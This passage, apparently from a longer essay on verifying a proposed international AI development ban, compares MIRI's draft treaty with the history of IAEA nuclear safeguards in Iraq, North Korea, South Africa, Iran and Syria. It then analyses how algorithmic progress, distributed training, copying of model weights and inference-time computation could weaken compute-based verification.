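MIRI doesn't want to wait for secure chips. Until they are ready, inspectors with constant physical access would do much of what the chips might do. A version of MIRI's treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It lists on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic, along with chip-based methods and re-running declared work. The treaty's technical staff would choose among these methods and update them. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, but only three include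 re-running declared work.

An inspector in a computer hall can't see what the chips are calculating, but can confirm that nobody has replaced or rewired the equipment, read instruments that the owner doesn't control, and make sure that sensors stay in place. The draft would also let the inspectorate limit how the chips work, for example by restricting the speed of the connections between them. Large-scale training usually needs very fast connections, while much inference can run on slower ones, so an inspector could rule out some kinds of training by checking the cables and switches, without examining any program. The inspectorate could also limit the number of operations per second or the numerical precision of the calculations.

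If none of this gives enough assurance, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fallback reliable, so they expect that states could prevent violations at monitored facilities even if the more sophisticated methods failed. They add that a lower compute threshold would not by itself undermine this, because the monitoring covers every chip, but monitoring would become more expensive as more actors became able to break the rules.

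Their argument is convincing for monitored facilities, where a chip without power is about as easy to verify as a sealed can of plutonium. But switching chips off also ends the permitted uses that MIRI's draft is supposed to preserve, and some of the world's largest companies own these chips. A nuclear power plant can keep running while the IAEA safeguards its fuel, which has probably made inspections much easier for states to accept. Until engineers can reliably distinguish permitted from forbidden work, the parties to an AI agreement would often have to choose between stopping legitimate computing and accepting some uncertainty about what the chips are doing.

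## How undeclared nuclear facilities were missed and found

Safeguards inspectors count and seal only what a state has listed in its declaration. The declaration is correct if the listed material is present in the stated amounts, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Material accounting mainly checks correctness. For about twenty years the IAEA checked little else in NPT states, and several governments worked on secret nuclear facilities while their declared ones passed inspection. A registry of AI chips would have the same limitation, because an accurate count of registered chips would not reveal unregistered ones.

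### Why inspectors checked only what states declared

Hiding a stock of uranium had always violated a state's comprehensive safeguards agreement, but inspectors had routine access only to declared facilities and few means of looking elsewhere. The IAEA also had two powers it was not using. Baker notes that it later concluded that its existing agreements already allowed it to take environmental samples and to demand design information earlier.

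Baker collects four explanations that experts have given for this gap. The negotiators of the early 1970s expected intelligence agencies to find secret facilities and report them. They thought most states could not build a self-contained nuclear industry. They considered far-reaching searches politically unacceptable, and they knew of no good method for finding hidden plants. The experts cite little evidence for these explanations. Baker thinks the trust in intelligence agencies was mistaken, while the other assumptions were true at the time but later stopped being true.

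### Iraq before and after 1991

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared fuel in place. Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited. Neither the IAEA nor foreign intelligence agencies understood how large the program was.

Inspectors discovered Iraq's undeclared nuclear program only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to accept inspections at undeclared sites. An Iraqi defector described machines called calutrons, which use a magnetic field to separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then dropped them as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for them. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts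 away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired into the air. In September another team found documents on weapon design in Baghdad, and Iraqi officials kept the team in a parking lot for four days to stop it from leaving with the papers.

The defector provided the lead, and the inspectors then found equipment and documents that Iraq could not explain away. They could do so only because Iraq's military defeat had given them rights that no ordinary safeguards agreement provided. The Iraqi case became the main argument for strengthening the safeguards system.

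### What a cotton swipe can reveal

Inspections in Iraq also showed that inspectors could learn a lot from dust. Even in a well-run plant, work with uranium or plutonium releases tiny particles that settle on walls, floors and ventilation ducts. In environmental sampling, an inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth about 10 centimeters square and seals it in two bags to prevent contamination. Inspectors can also sample soil, water or plants.

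Analysts at a specialized laboratory search the sample for particles of uranium or plutonium and measure them one at a time in a mass spectrometer. This instrument gives the atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of lighter atoms more, so analysts can count each isotope separately. A particle of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimeter wide weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram but contains some 13 billion uranium atoms. If the uranium is natural, about 90 million of those atoms are uranium-235, which is enough to measure the ratio of the isotopes.

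Measuring single particles matters because a few grains of highly enriched uranium would disappear in the average of a dusty sample. The isotopes then show what somebody did with the material:

| What analysts find in a particle | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Uranium with the natural 0.7 percent of uranium-235, in a chemical form that does not occur in nature | Somebody processed natural uranium, for example into reactor fuel |
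| More than 0.7 percent uranium-235 | Enrichment |
| Less than 0.7 percent uranium-235 | Waste from enrichment, or uranium used in a reactor |
| Uranium-236, which is almost absent from nature | The uranium has been in a reactor |
| Plutonium with little plutonium-240 | The fuel spent only a short time in the reactor, which suits weapons |
| Americium-241 together with plutonium | The time since somebody separated the plutonium |

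Cleaning a building may not remove the evidence. A milligram of such dust contains about 170 million particles, so a crew that removed 99.99 percent of them would leave about 17,000. Inspectors need only a few, and many of those left would be in cracks and drains or under fresh paint. A state can improve its chances by tearing down the building and carting away the soil, but demolition is easy to see in satellite images.

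The method works only if inspectors can reach the site or somewhere very near it. Particles also travel on equipment, so a positive result can come from activity at the factory that made a machine rather than at the workshop where inspectors found it.

### North Korea's plutonium and South Africa's bombs

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its first declaration, the government reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single campaign in 1990. IAEA inspectors took swipe samples at the plant in Yongbyon, and analysis of the samples contradicted this account.

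The evidence came from radioactive decay. Plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. The chemical process that separates plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, so the amount starts again from zero. After *t* years,

americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1.

The ratio is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. The samples contained particles of several ages, which pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. A single campaign in 1990 should have left particles of only one age. The plutonium North Korea showed to inspectors also did not match the waste that supposedly came from the same batch.

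Inspectors therefore noticed the discrepancy first. To work out how much plutonium was missing, they needed to see the waste from the other campaigns. US satellite images showed two sites near Yongbyon that looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, which gives inspectors more access than a routine one. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced it would leave the NPT. The samples had proved the declaration false, but the missing plutonium could have been anywhere from some grams to enough for one or two bombs.

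South Africa's government, by contrast, wanted the IAEA to believe it. The country joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that autumn. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before joining. Foreign governments had long suspected it of building bombs, and Soviet satellites had photographed a test site in the Kalahari in 1977. The IAEA now had to judge whether South Africa had declared all of its highly enriched uranium.

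Inspectors reconstructed the history of the enrichment plant from its operating records. All the uranium-235 that enters such a plant has to leave it, either in the enriched product or in the waste, so inspectors could compare the product on record with the amount the plant should have made. This calculation is very sensitive to small errors. If inspectors overestimated the uranium-235 content of 100 tonnes of waste uranium by 0.03 percentage points, they would miss 30 kg of uranium-235 in the product, which is more than a significant quantity.

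The IAEA could reduce this uncertainty because South Africa cooperated. Mayhew and colleagues report that South Africa gave inspectors access "any time, anywhere", so they could check the records against buildings, equipment and waste. The inspectors found no sign that the inventory was incomplete. This does not prove that it was complete, but it is probably the most that any inspection of a past program can provide.

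### What the Additional Protocol changed

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. It requires the state to report more and lets inspectors visit more places.

The protocol requires states to report uranium mines, closed nuclear facilities, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and factories for equipment such as centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Before the protocol, a government did not have to declare a centrifuge factory that held no uranium. Under the protocol, if a tip leads inspectors to an unreported factory, they have found a violation even if they have not found any uranium.

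Inspectors can visit the reported places on 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to go anywhere else in the country, but there they may at first only take environmental samples. If the samples do not settle the question, they may look around and use radiation detectors. A state that says it cannot give access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at a neighboring location or in some other way.

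The protocol is voluntary. Baker wrote in 2023 that more than half of the non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT had adopted it, though many had not. The IAEA lacks the means to check for undeclared facilities in states without the protocol, so it does not conclude that those states have none.

### Iran's enrichment plant and its workshop

An exiled opposition group exposed the next large secret program, in Iran. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, which wanted to bring down the Islamic Republic, announced that the country was building secret nuclear facilities, including one at Natanz that turned out to be a large enrichment plant. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) credits the group with the discovery, but it is still disputed whether the group found the site itself or received the information from an intelligence agency.

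The plant at Natanz did not by itself prove a violation. Under the rules Iran then followed, a state had to report a new facility only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it, and the plant was still under construction. When IAEA officials visited in February 2003, they saw more than a hundred working centrifuges. Iran said it had developed them without testing any with uranium, which the IAEA's experts found hard to believe.

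Iran had made centrifuge parts at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. It kept inspectors from taking samples there until August 2003, and by then it had extensively renovated the building. Swipe samples still picked up particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything in Iran's declaration. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas and had not reported the tests, as it was required to do.

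Some of the particles were highly enriched, and Iran said they had come into the country on second-hand centrifuge parts. The IAEA later compared them with samples from Pakistan, the source of the parts, and found Iran's explanation largely right. The swipes had exposed a false declaration, and further analysis removed the strongest apparent evidence that Iran had already made highly enriched uranium.

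### Syria from 2007 to 2026

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria, and Syria began clearing the site within weeks. The site became public knowledge only after the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear* (2026). In April 2008, the IAEA received its first information that the building had been a reactor, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010).

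Inspectors visited once, in June 2008. Their samples contained many particles of what the IAEA (2009) called anthropogenic natural uranium, meaning chemically processed uranium with natural isotope ratios. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli bombs. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*, Syria provided no documents to support this account and stopped discussing substantive questions with the IAEA. Syria also refused inspectors access to three other sites that foreign governments had linked to the reactor.

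Inspectors found one sign of undeclared nuclear work in Syria on their own. *IAEA Report on Syria* (Albright and Brannan, 2009) explains that they took routine samples from the hot cells, or shielded rooms for handling radioactive material, of a declared research reactor in Damascus. The samples contained processed uranium of a type that Syria had not declared there. This finding did not lead inspectors to the undeclared reactor, which Israel had already destroyed.

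In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and in June its board found Syria in violation of its safeguards agreement. The investigation then made little progress for more than a decade. In 2024 Syria let inspectors take samples at the three related locations. One of them had particles consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, according to Arms Control Today (2025).

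The rest of the evidence emerged after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. On 17 July 2026 the new government wrote to the IAEA about another hidden site. ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that inspectors had to tear down walls to reach the material, about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods. The 73 tonnes amount to about seven significant quantities of 10 tonnes each. Syria had probably hidden the metal since before the bombing.

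Excavation at Dair Alzour also uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026), the IAEA has now confirmed a nearly finished gas-cooled reactor similar to the one at Yongbyon, as well as a plant that made its fuel and a fuel store. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that another location had a role in plans to reprocess used fuel.

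Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States had monitored a facility called Site 99 for two years, and that Israeli officials believed it held material from the reactor project. But this intelligence had gaps. Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026) notes that US officials had described the newly found material as uranium oxide. Inspectors established that it was metal, mostly finished fuel, which ties it much more closely to a reactor.

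Nineteen years after the bombing, it is still unclear where the uranium came from and what the reactor was for. Britain's representative has asked the IAEA for updates on the uranium's origin (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that the reactor's design was very efficient for producing weapons material but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, sees no evidence of a Syrian weapons program. He told AFP that Syria may have meant to make plutonium for North Korea (Arab News, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*).

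### Baker's claim about the record

The cases above strongly support one half of Baker's claim, that the weaker verification systems failed repeatedly. By one count that Baker uses, seven states without nuclear weapons pursued them while belonging to the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Under comprehensive safeguards alone, the IAEA caught only one of the seven, North Korea, whose false declaration inspectors discovered almost immediately. It missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, research in Yugoslavia, and purchases abroad by South Korea.

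Safeguards at declared facilities have a better record. Baker writes that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq came close after invading Kuwait in August 1990, when it started a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, but the war interrupted the work a few months later. States that cheat have generally preferred to build undeclared facilities, which suggests that they took the accounting at declared ones seriously.

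The other half of the claim is that the strongest systems have had no known major failure. The evidence here is much thinner, because few states are known to have pursued secret weapons programs under those systems. Baker knows of only one, Iran, that did so with an Additional Protocol in operation, and calls the protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. One detection in one attempt is compatible with almost any level of reliability, since even a system that caught only half of all secret programs would have a half chance of catching the first.

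Iran is also an imperfect test of the protocol. Inspectors used their wider access to sample three suspect sites and found processed uranium at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain, but states had supplied tips about at least some of these sites. In 2025 the IAEA traced most of the activity to a secret program that had ended in the early 2000s, though Iran had kept some material or contaminated equipment at one site until 2018. The protocol helped inspectors prove old violations, but it has not yet revealed a new weapons program in time to stop it.

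The other strong systems in Baker's comparison have also faced few serious challenges. The only accusation of secret, serious cheating under the US–Russian treaties with extensive inspections came in 2014, when the United States said that Russia had tested a banned missile. Baker tentatively counts this as a success and credits it mostly to satellites and other national technical means. The test-ban network has clearly detected only North Korean tests, all of which the government itself announced.

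Few states may have tried to cheat under the Additional Protocol, either because it deters them or because the states that volunteer for it mostly have nothing to hide. Syria, for example, has never brought a protocol into force, and Iran stopped applying its own. Deterrence would be a success, though it would not show up as a detection. Both explanations are probably partly true, but the record does not show how much each contributes.

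Baker acknowledges that some secret programs may still be undiscovered, but gives two reasons to think there are few. A state that builds a bomb usually wants others to know, for deterrence or prestige, and new leaders often expose the secrets of old ones. These are good reasons to doubt that many countries have hidden arsenals, but they are less reassuring about unfinished programs, which a government has no reason to advertise. Syria's fuel remained hidden until the country had a new government, and nobody can predict when that will happen elsewhere.

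The IAEA is cautious about concluding that a state has declared everything. In 2021, 132 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and the agency had not finished evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared nuclear material or activities. The number of unfinished evaluations was almost the same before the pandemic. The lack of known failures in those 60 states is therefore partly due to the evaluations being unfinished.

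### Why intelligence agencies still need inspectors

In most of these cases, the decisive early leads came from outside the IAEA: a defector in Iraq, exiles in Iran, and Israeli and US intelligence in Syria. Baker considers tips from intelligence agencies irreplaceable for finding undeclared facilities, because the IAEA has no comparable process. A skeptic could conclude that intelligence agencies find the facilities and inspectors only confirm what powerful governments already know.

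Baker replies that a government's accusation rarely persuades other governments by itself. Intelligence agencies hide their methods and serve one country's interests. The IAEA can send inspectors from many countries, take samples that several laboratories analyze, and give the accused state a chance to answer. After the United States published its account of the Syrian reactor in 2008, other governments could have dismissed it as an excuse for Israel's attack, but the uranium that IAEA inspectors found in the soil was harder to dismiss.

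Inspectors can also show that a tip is wrong. In early 2003 the United States claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. IAEA inspectors, who had returned to Iraq in late 2002, visited the suspected sites. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived program, and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators later confirmed that Iraq had not restarted the program.

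This makes the right to follow up a tip as important as the tip itself. Baker points out that intelligence is much more useful in states with an Additional Protocol, because the IAEA can go and look there. The IAEA can also report a state without proof of a diversion if it cannot verify that the state is complying. Refusing access can therefore count against a state, as it did for North Korea. In practice, the agency seems to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

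### Finding undeclared AI projects

To find undeclared sites under a ban on AI development, inspectors would need the same combination of leads and access. Satellites could supply some of the leads, but only for large facilities. The rest would have to come from intelligence agencies, employees and trade records.

Trade records should be more useful for chips than they have been for nuclear equipment. Iran and Libya bought centrifuge technology through a smuggling network with suppliers in several countries, while almost all advanced AI chips come from a few factories. If a manufacturer's records show 5,000 chips sold to a company that declares 3,000, monitors know how many are missing and whom to ask. This comparison works best for new chips, since the existing stock includes roughly a million that researchers may not be able to trace.

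Inspectors enforcing an AI ban would need faster access than they had in Syria. There, they arrived nine months after the bombing, when Syria had already cleared the site, and still found uranium in the soil. A training run leaves no such residue in a building. An owner could erase the logs, copy the weights to a drive and ship the chips elsewhere, and inspectors who arrived nine months later would find an empty hall with a large power connection. With 10,000 H100s, a run that breaks MIRI's limit takes less than three days, so even the 24 hours' notice required by the Additional Protocol would take up more than a third of the time available to catch it in progress.

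MIRI's cap on chips outside monitored facilities would partly compensate for this, because it makes the undeclared hardware itself a violation, and chips are harder to dispose of than files. The Additional Protocol does the same with an unreported centrifuge factory.

The parties would also have to decide when to grant these rights. Baker recommends starting with a limited verification system and expanding it when there is political support, as the IAEA did. The IAEA's members could introduce new inspection technology by majority vote, but wider access required each state to ratify a new agreement. Twenty-nine years after the board approved the Additional Protocol, the European Union and Britain are still urging Syria to adopt one. An AI agreement that began with limited inspections would have the same weakness unless its members agreed at the start that a majority could extend access to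 undeclared sites in every member state.

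## AI work that needs no large facility

A search for undeclared sites can succeed only if the forbidden work needs a site that inspectors can detect. The argument from precedent therefore depends on the claim that dangerous AI development, like bomb-making, needs scarce physical things that leave signatures. That claim could fail in five ways. Better algorithms could reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous model. Developers could spread training over many small sites, or copy an existing model and train it further. They could also improve a finished model's results by using more computation when it runs. And researchers could make progress through ideas and small experiments. All five still involve some chips, but far fewer in one place than a large training run does.

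### How many chips a training run takes

The largest models still depend on scarce physical resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

The times given earlier are based on training at about half of an H100's rated speed of 10^15 operations a second. The table uses a more conservative 40 percent, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

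| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Nobody could repeat one of today's largest training runs in a container or a basement. The time needed to reach MIRI's lower limits is less reassuring and depends on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than 16-bit but twice as fast, and find that 16 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. They call this realistic but optimistic. Someone with the 16 chips allowed without monitoring would therefore stay below the prohibited level for between two and five years, if algorithms don't improve in the meantime.

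### Better algorithms

An algorithm is more efficient if it reaches the same performance with fewer operations. In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and others compared hundreds of language models and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, close to a factor of 3 a year. MIRI uses this figure in its draft.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher estimate by a different method. They used scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

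capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by some amount in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(rise in b ÷ k). They found a yearly rise of 0.297 and an average k of 0.168, so the factor is e^1.77, or about 6.

This estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of k. To measure k, researchers need models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes, and Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta. Two imply gains of 4 and 5 times a year, and the third implies 20. With statistical error included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the family that gives the highest figure, but found no strong reason to leave it out.

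Some estimates count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Developers also improve models through post-training, the training that follows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic, an AI company, that improvements after pre-training add another factor of 3 a year. Combined with a factor of 3 from pre-training, that makes a factor of 9 a year. Multiplying Ho and colleagues' factor of 6 by the post-training factor would count much of the benefit of post-training twice, because their benchmark scores come from finished models.

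The differences between these estimates compound quickly. The table applies several of them to a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today. The lowest rate comes from a study discussed below.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after four years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until the model needs only 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 5 × 10^22 | 3 months | 6.2 |
| 3 times | 1.2 × 10^22 | 22 days | 4.2 |
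| 6 times | 8 × 10^20 | 1.4 days | 2.6 |
| 9 times | 1.5 × 10^20 | 7 hours | 2.1 |

If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that MIRI's draft forbids today would be close to the unregulated range in four years, and with a factor of 6 it would be well inside that range.

In four years, 16 chips may still be too few to train a dangerous model. The dangerous level may be far above 10^24 FLOP, since by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more computation than that. If the dangerous level is 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, it would take more than ten years to fall to 10^22 if the computation required shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, or about six years if it shrinks by a factor of 6. Some rival proposals would forbid training only above 10^27 FLOP, which is a thousand times MIRI's limit and equivalent to a little over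 six years of progress at the slower rate.

### Whether the gains continue at small scale

Some evidence suggests that efficiency gains depend on size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) removed recent improvements from a modern language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the computation, and all those tested reduced it by less than a factor of 10 combined.

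The largest gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical computing budget in 2023, and estimated that an LSTM would need several hundred times as much computation at that scale. They could account for a total gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1 times a year, compared with the 22,000 times that the 2024 study had found.

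Limits on computation, including legal ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress. If a new method helps more in larger runs, a developer restricted to small runs gains less from it. The developer may not even notice the method, because one that would greatly improve large runs can look unimpressive in small ones.

This is the best available reason to think that a cap on training would by itself slow the fall in requirements, but the study has limits. The models in its scaling experiments had at most 29 million weights, and the results for larger ones are extrapolations. It also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The study also uses "small" for far less training than MIRI's draft does. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress had been slow at around 10^16 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in two seconds. Their estimate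 of 2.1 times a year applies to about 10^22 FLOP, the amount of training that the draft would leave unsupervised.

Progress that comes in jumps would also give inspectors less warning. Scher and colleagues credit the transformer with a 7.2-fold gain, or about two years of ordinary progress at once. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets, which would be four years' worth. If an agreement's limits assumed a steady threefold gain each year, a jump could make them out of date within months.

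### Why plutonium is an easier thing to ration

A bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, which depends on the properties of atomic nuclei. Designers can reduce this minimum by surrounding the material with a reflector or compressing it harder, so some critics consider the IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium too high. But there is a physical limit to how far designers can reduce it. If the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen by a factor of 3 every year, 8 kg would have become about 100 grams after four years, and inspectors could not have kept track of it.

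Centrifuges made secret uranium enrichment harder to detect, as Iran's plant at Natanz showed, because they use a small fraction of the electricity that earlier plants used and fit in ordinary industrial buildings. But even the best centrifuge has to start with a certain amount of uranium, so accounting for the material remained useful. An AI agreement has no equally stable quantity to monitor, because better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given result.

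Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, repeat a contrast that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew in 2023 between nuclear weapons, which are physical and need substantial infrastructure, and AI, which is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. This description of AI is wrong for today's largest training runs, which occupy some of the biggest computing facilities in the world. It better describes where new methods come from, and how training runs that once needed large facilities could later be done in small ones.

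Fujimoto and Benz also point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, such as neutron readings from a missile's warheads. AI has no comparable measurement that would reveal a harmful system in advance.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange so much data. Suppose several sites together train a model with 50 billion weights, and each training step takes five seconds. With the standard method, the sites have to combine their updates after every step. At 2 bytes per weight, each update is 100 gigabytes, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a good office connection of 1 gigabit a second, so the chips would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

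Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites merge their changes. If they merge every 500 steps, each site works for 42 minutes and then waits 13, losing about a quarter of its time. Compressing the updates would shorten the wait. The merged model may learn a little less from each step than a model trained in one building.

Training on widely separated machines has worked at moderate scale. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread over three continents. The training text was about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the run needed about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is six times MIRI's threshold for supervision and about a seventeenth of its upper limit. In 2025 the company followed with INTELLECT-2,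 a 32-billion-weight model made by further training an existing model. Much of the computing went into generating attempted answers, which the machines could do with little communication.

These projects are far smaller than frontier training runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP is more than 1,600 times as large as INTELLECT-1, and success at one size is weak evidence that a run a thousand times larger would work. But a run would need to be only 17 times as large as INTELLECT-1 to exceed MIRI's limit.

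Distributed training does not need a large building that inspectors could find. The 63 owners in the earlier example, with 16 legal chips each, could train together without moving their chips to one site. If they lost no time to communication, they could exceed 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state evading a ban would train this way, and that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centers, such as sites with around 5,000 chips. But if the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a single site with 5,000 H100s could exceed it in less than a week.

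MIRI's draft has several provisions meant to close this gap. It counts chips as one cluster if their owners have networked them to work together, however far apart they are. It caps the memory of an unmonitored cluster at 1,280 gigabytes. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a site of that size could train its own copy of a model with at most 80 billion weights. A developer could get around the cap by splitting one model between sites, but then the sites would have to communicate much more often. The draft also forbids research into better methods for distributed training.

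Inside monitored facilities, the limits on connection speed mentioned earlier would also hinder distributed training. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow ones to everything else. Such a group could still serve customers because text takes up little space. Sending 100,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes each requires only about 3 megabits a second. At that speed, one update of the 50-billion-weight model would take almost three days to send. Even if developers compressed the update tenfold, each site would wait seven hours for every 42 minutes of training.

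Unmonitored sites have no such device limiting their connections, so inspectors would have to detect distributed training from its network traffic. Unlike ordinary training, it sends some of the data exchanged between chips over public networks. Encryption hides the content of this traffic but not its volume. However, a burst of 100 gigabytes every hour could also come from a company backing up its files, and nobody has published a test of how well monitors could tell the two apart.

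### Copies and further training

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at 1 byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive and takes a little over an hour to send at 1 gigabit a second. Whoever receives it has the trained model without having used any of the chips that trained it.

Nuclear material accounting can't be adapted to AI models. If somebody takes 8 kg of plutonium, the plant has 8 kg less, and inspectors have a chance of finding the shortage. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so there is no shortage to find. Disarmament is also harder to confirm. South Africa could dismantle its bombs and show inspectors the uranium, but a government that deletes a model can't prove that no copy remains.

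Developers have already published the weights of many models, so it is too late to control copies of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, but they try to prevent large modifications with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training for any model that exists when the agreement takes effect.

There is good reason for a stricter limit on post-training. DeepSeek-V3 took an estimated 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model the company built by further training V3, brought the total to about 4 × 10^24. Both numbers are rounded, but the difference suggests that the extra training took several times the proposed limit. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that moving from ordinary to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The limit would probably have blocked that change at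 the efficiency of the time, but it could fail to block the next one because post-training methods are also improving.

An owner of 16 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP of post-training in about six months. The first 18 days would be below the threshold for supervision. This is more dangerous than 18 days of training from scratch, because the owner starts with a capable model. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because part of such a model's ability comes from computation that isn't counted in its own training total. An inspector who counted only the operations in the final run would underestimate a distilled model's ability for the same reason.

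The best way to protect unpublished models is to keep their weights from leaving the data center. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security around the weights and close monitoring of the facility. Of all the tasks in AI verification, this would be the most like guarding plutonium, except that weights can be copied, so one theft is enough to supply everyone.

Training leaves no trace comparable to uranium particles. An inspector who finds a suspicious model can test what it does, but can't learn when it was trained or how many operations the training used unless the chips or the developer kept records. Shavit's logs would provide such records, but only for chips covered by the scheme.

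### More computation when the model runs

A model can often do better on a hard problem by working through more steps before answering, or by making many attempts and having a program pick the best. Both methods use inference rather than training, so the weights don't change and a limit on training compute doesn't apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such methods improve capabilities after training, whereas the traditional approach relied mostly on larger training runs.

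The permitted 16 chips could do much of this work. Their 1,280 gigabytes of memory can hold a model with about a trillion weights at 1 byte each. If the model uses 100 billion of those weights for each token, producing a token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, and the chips could produce around a trillion tokens a year at the speed assumed for training. Chips usually run much less efficiently when generating text than when training, but even at a tenth of that speed they would produce about a million books' worth of text a year.

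This route depends on hardware more than copying does. A developer trains a model once, but inference uses computation every time the model runs. A project that needed millions of copies of a model working at once would need many chips, so a cap on unmonitored hardware would constrain it. The cap would be less effective against a small group that needs to solve one difficult problem and can wait.

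Inference is harder to supervise than training because so much of it is legal. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. They worry most about a model that does AI research, since it could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for the limits on hardware. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously good enough for that, and they wrote their draft on this assumption. They also warned that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. AI systems have improved considerably since then, so the assumption needs to be checked again.

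### Research with ideas and small experiments

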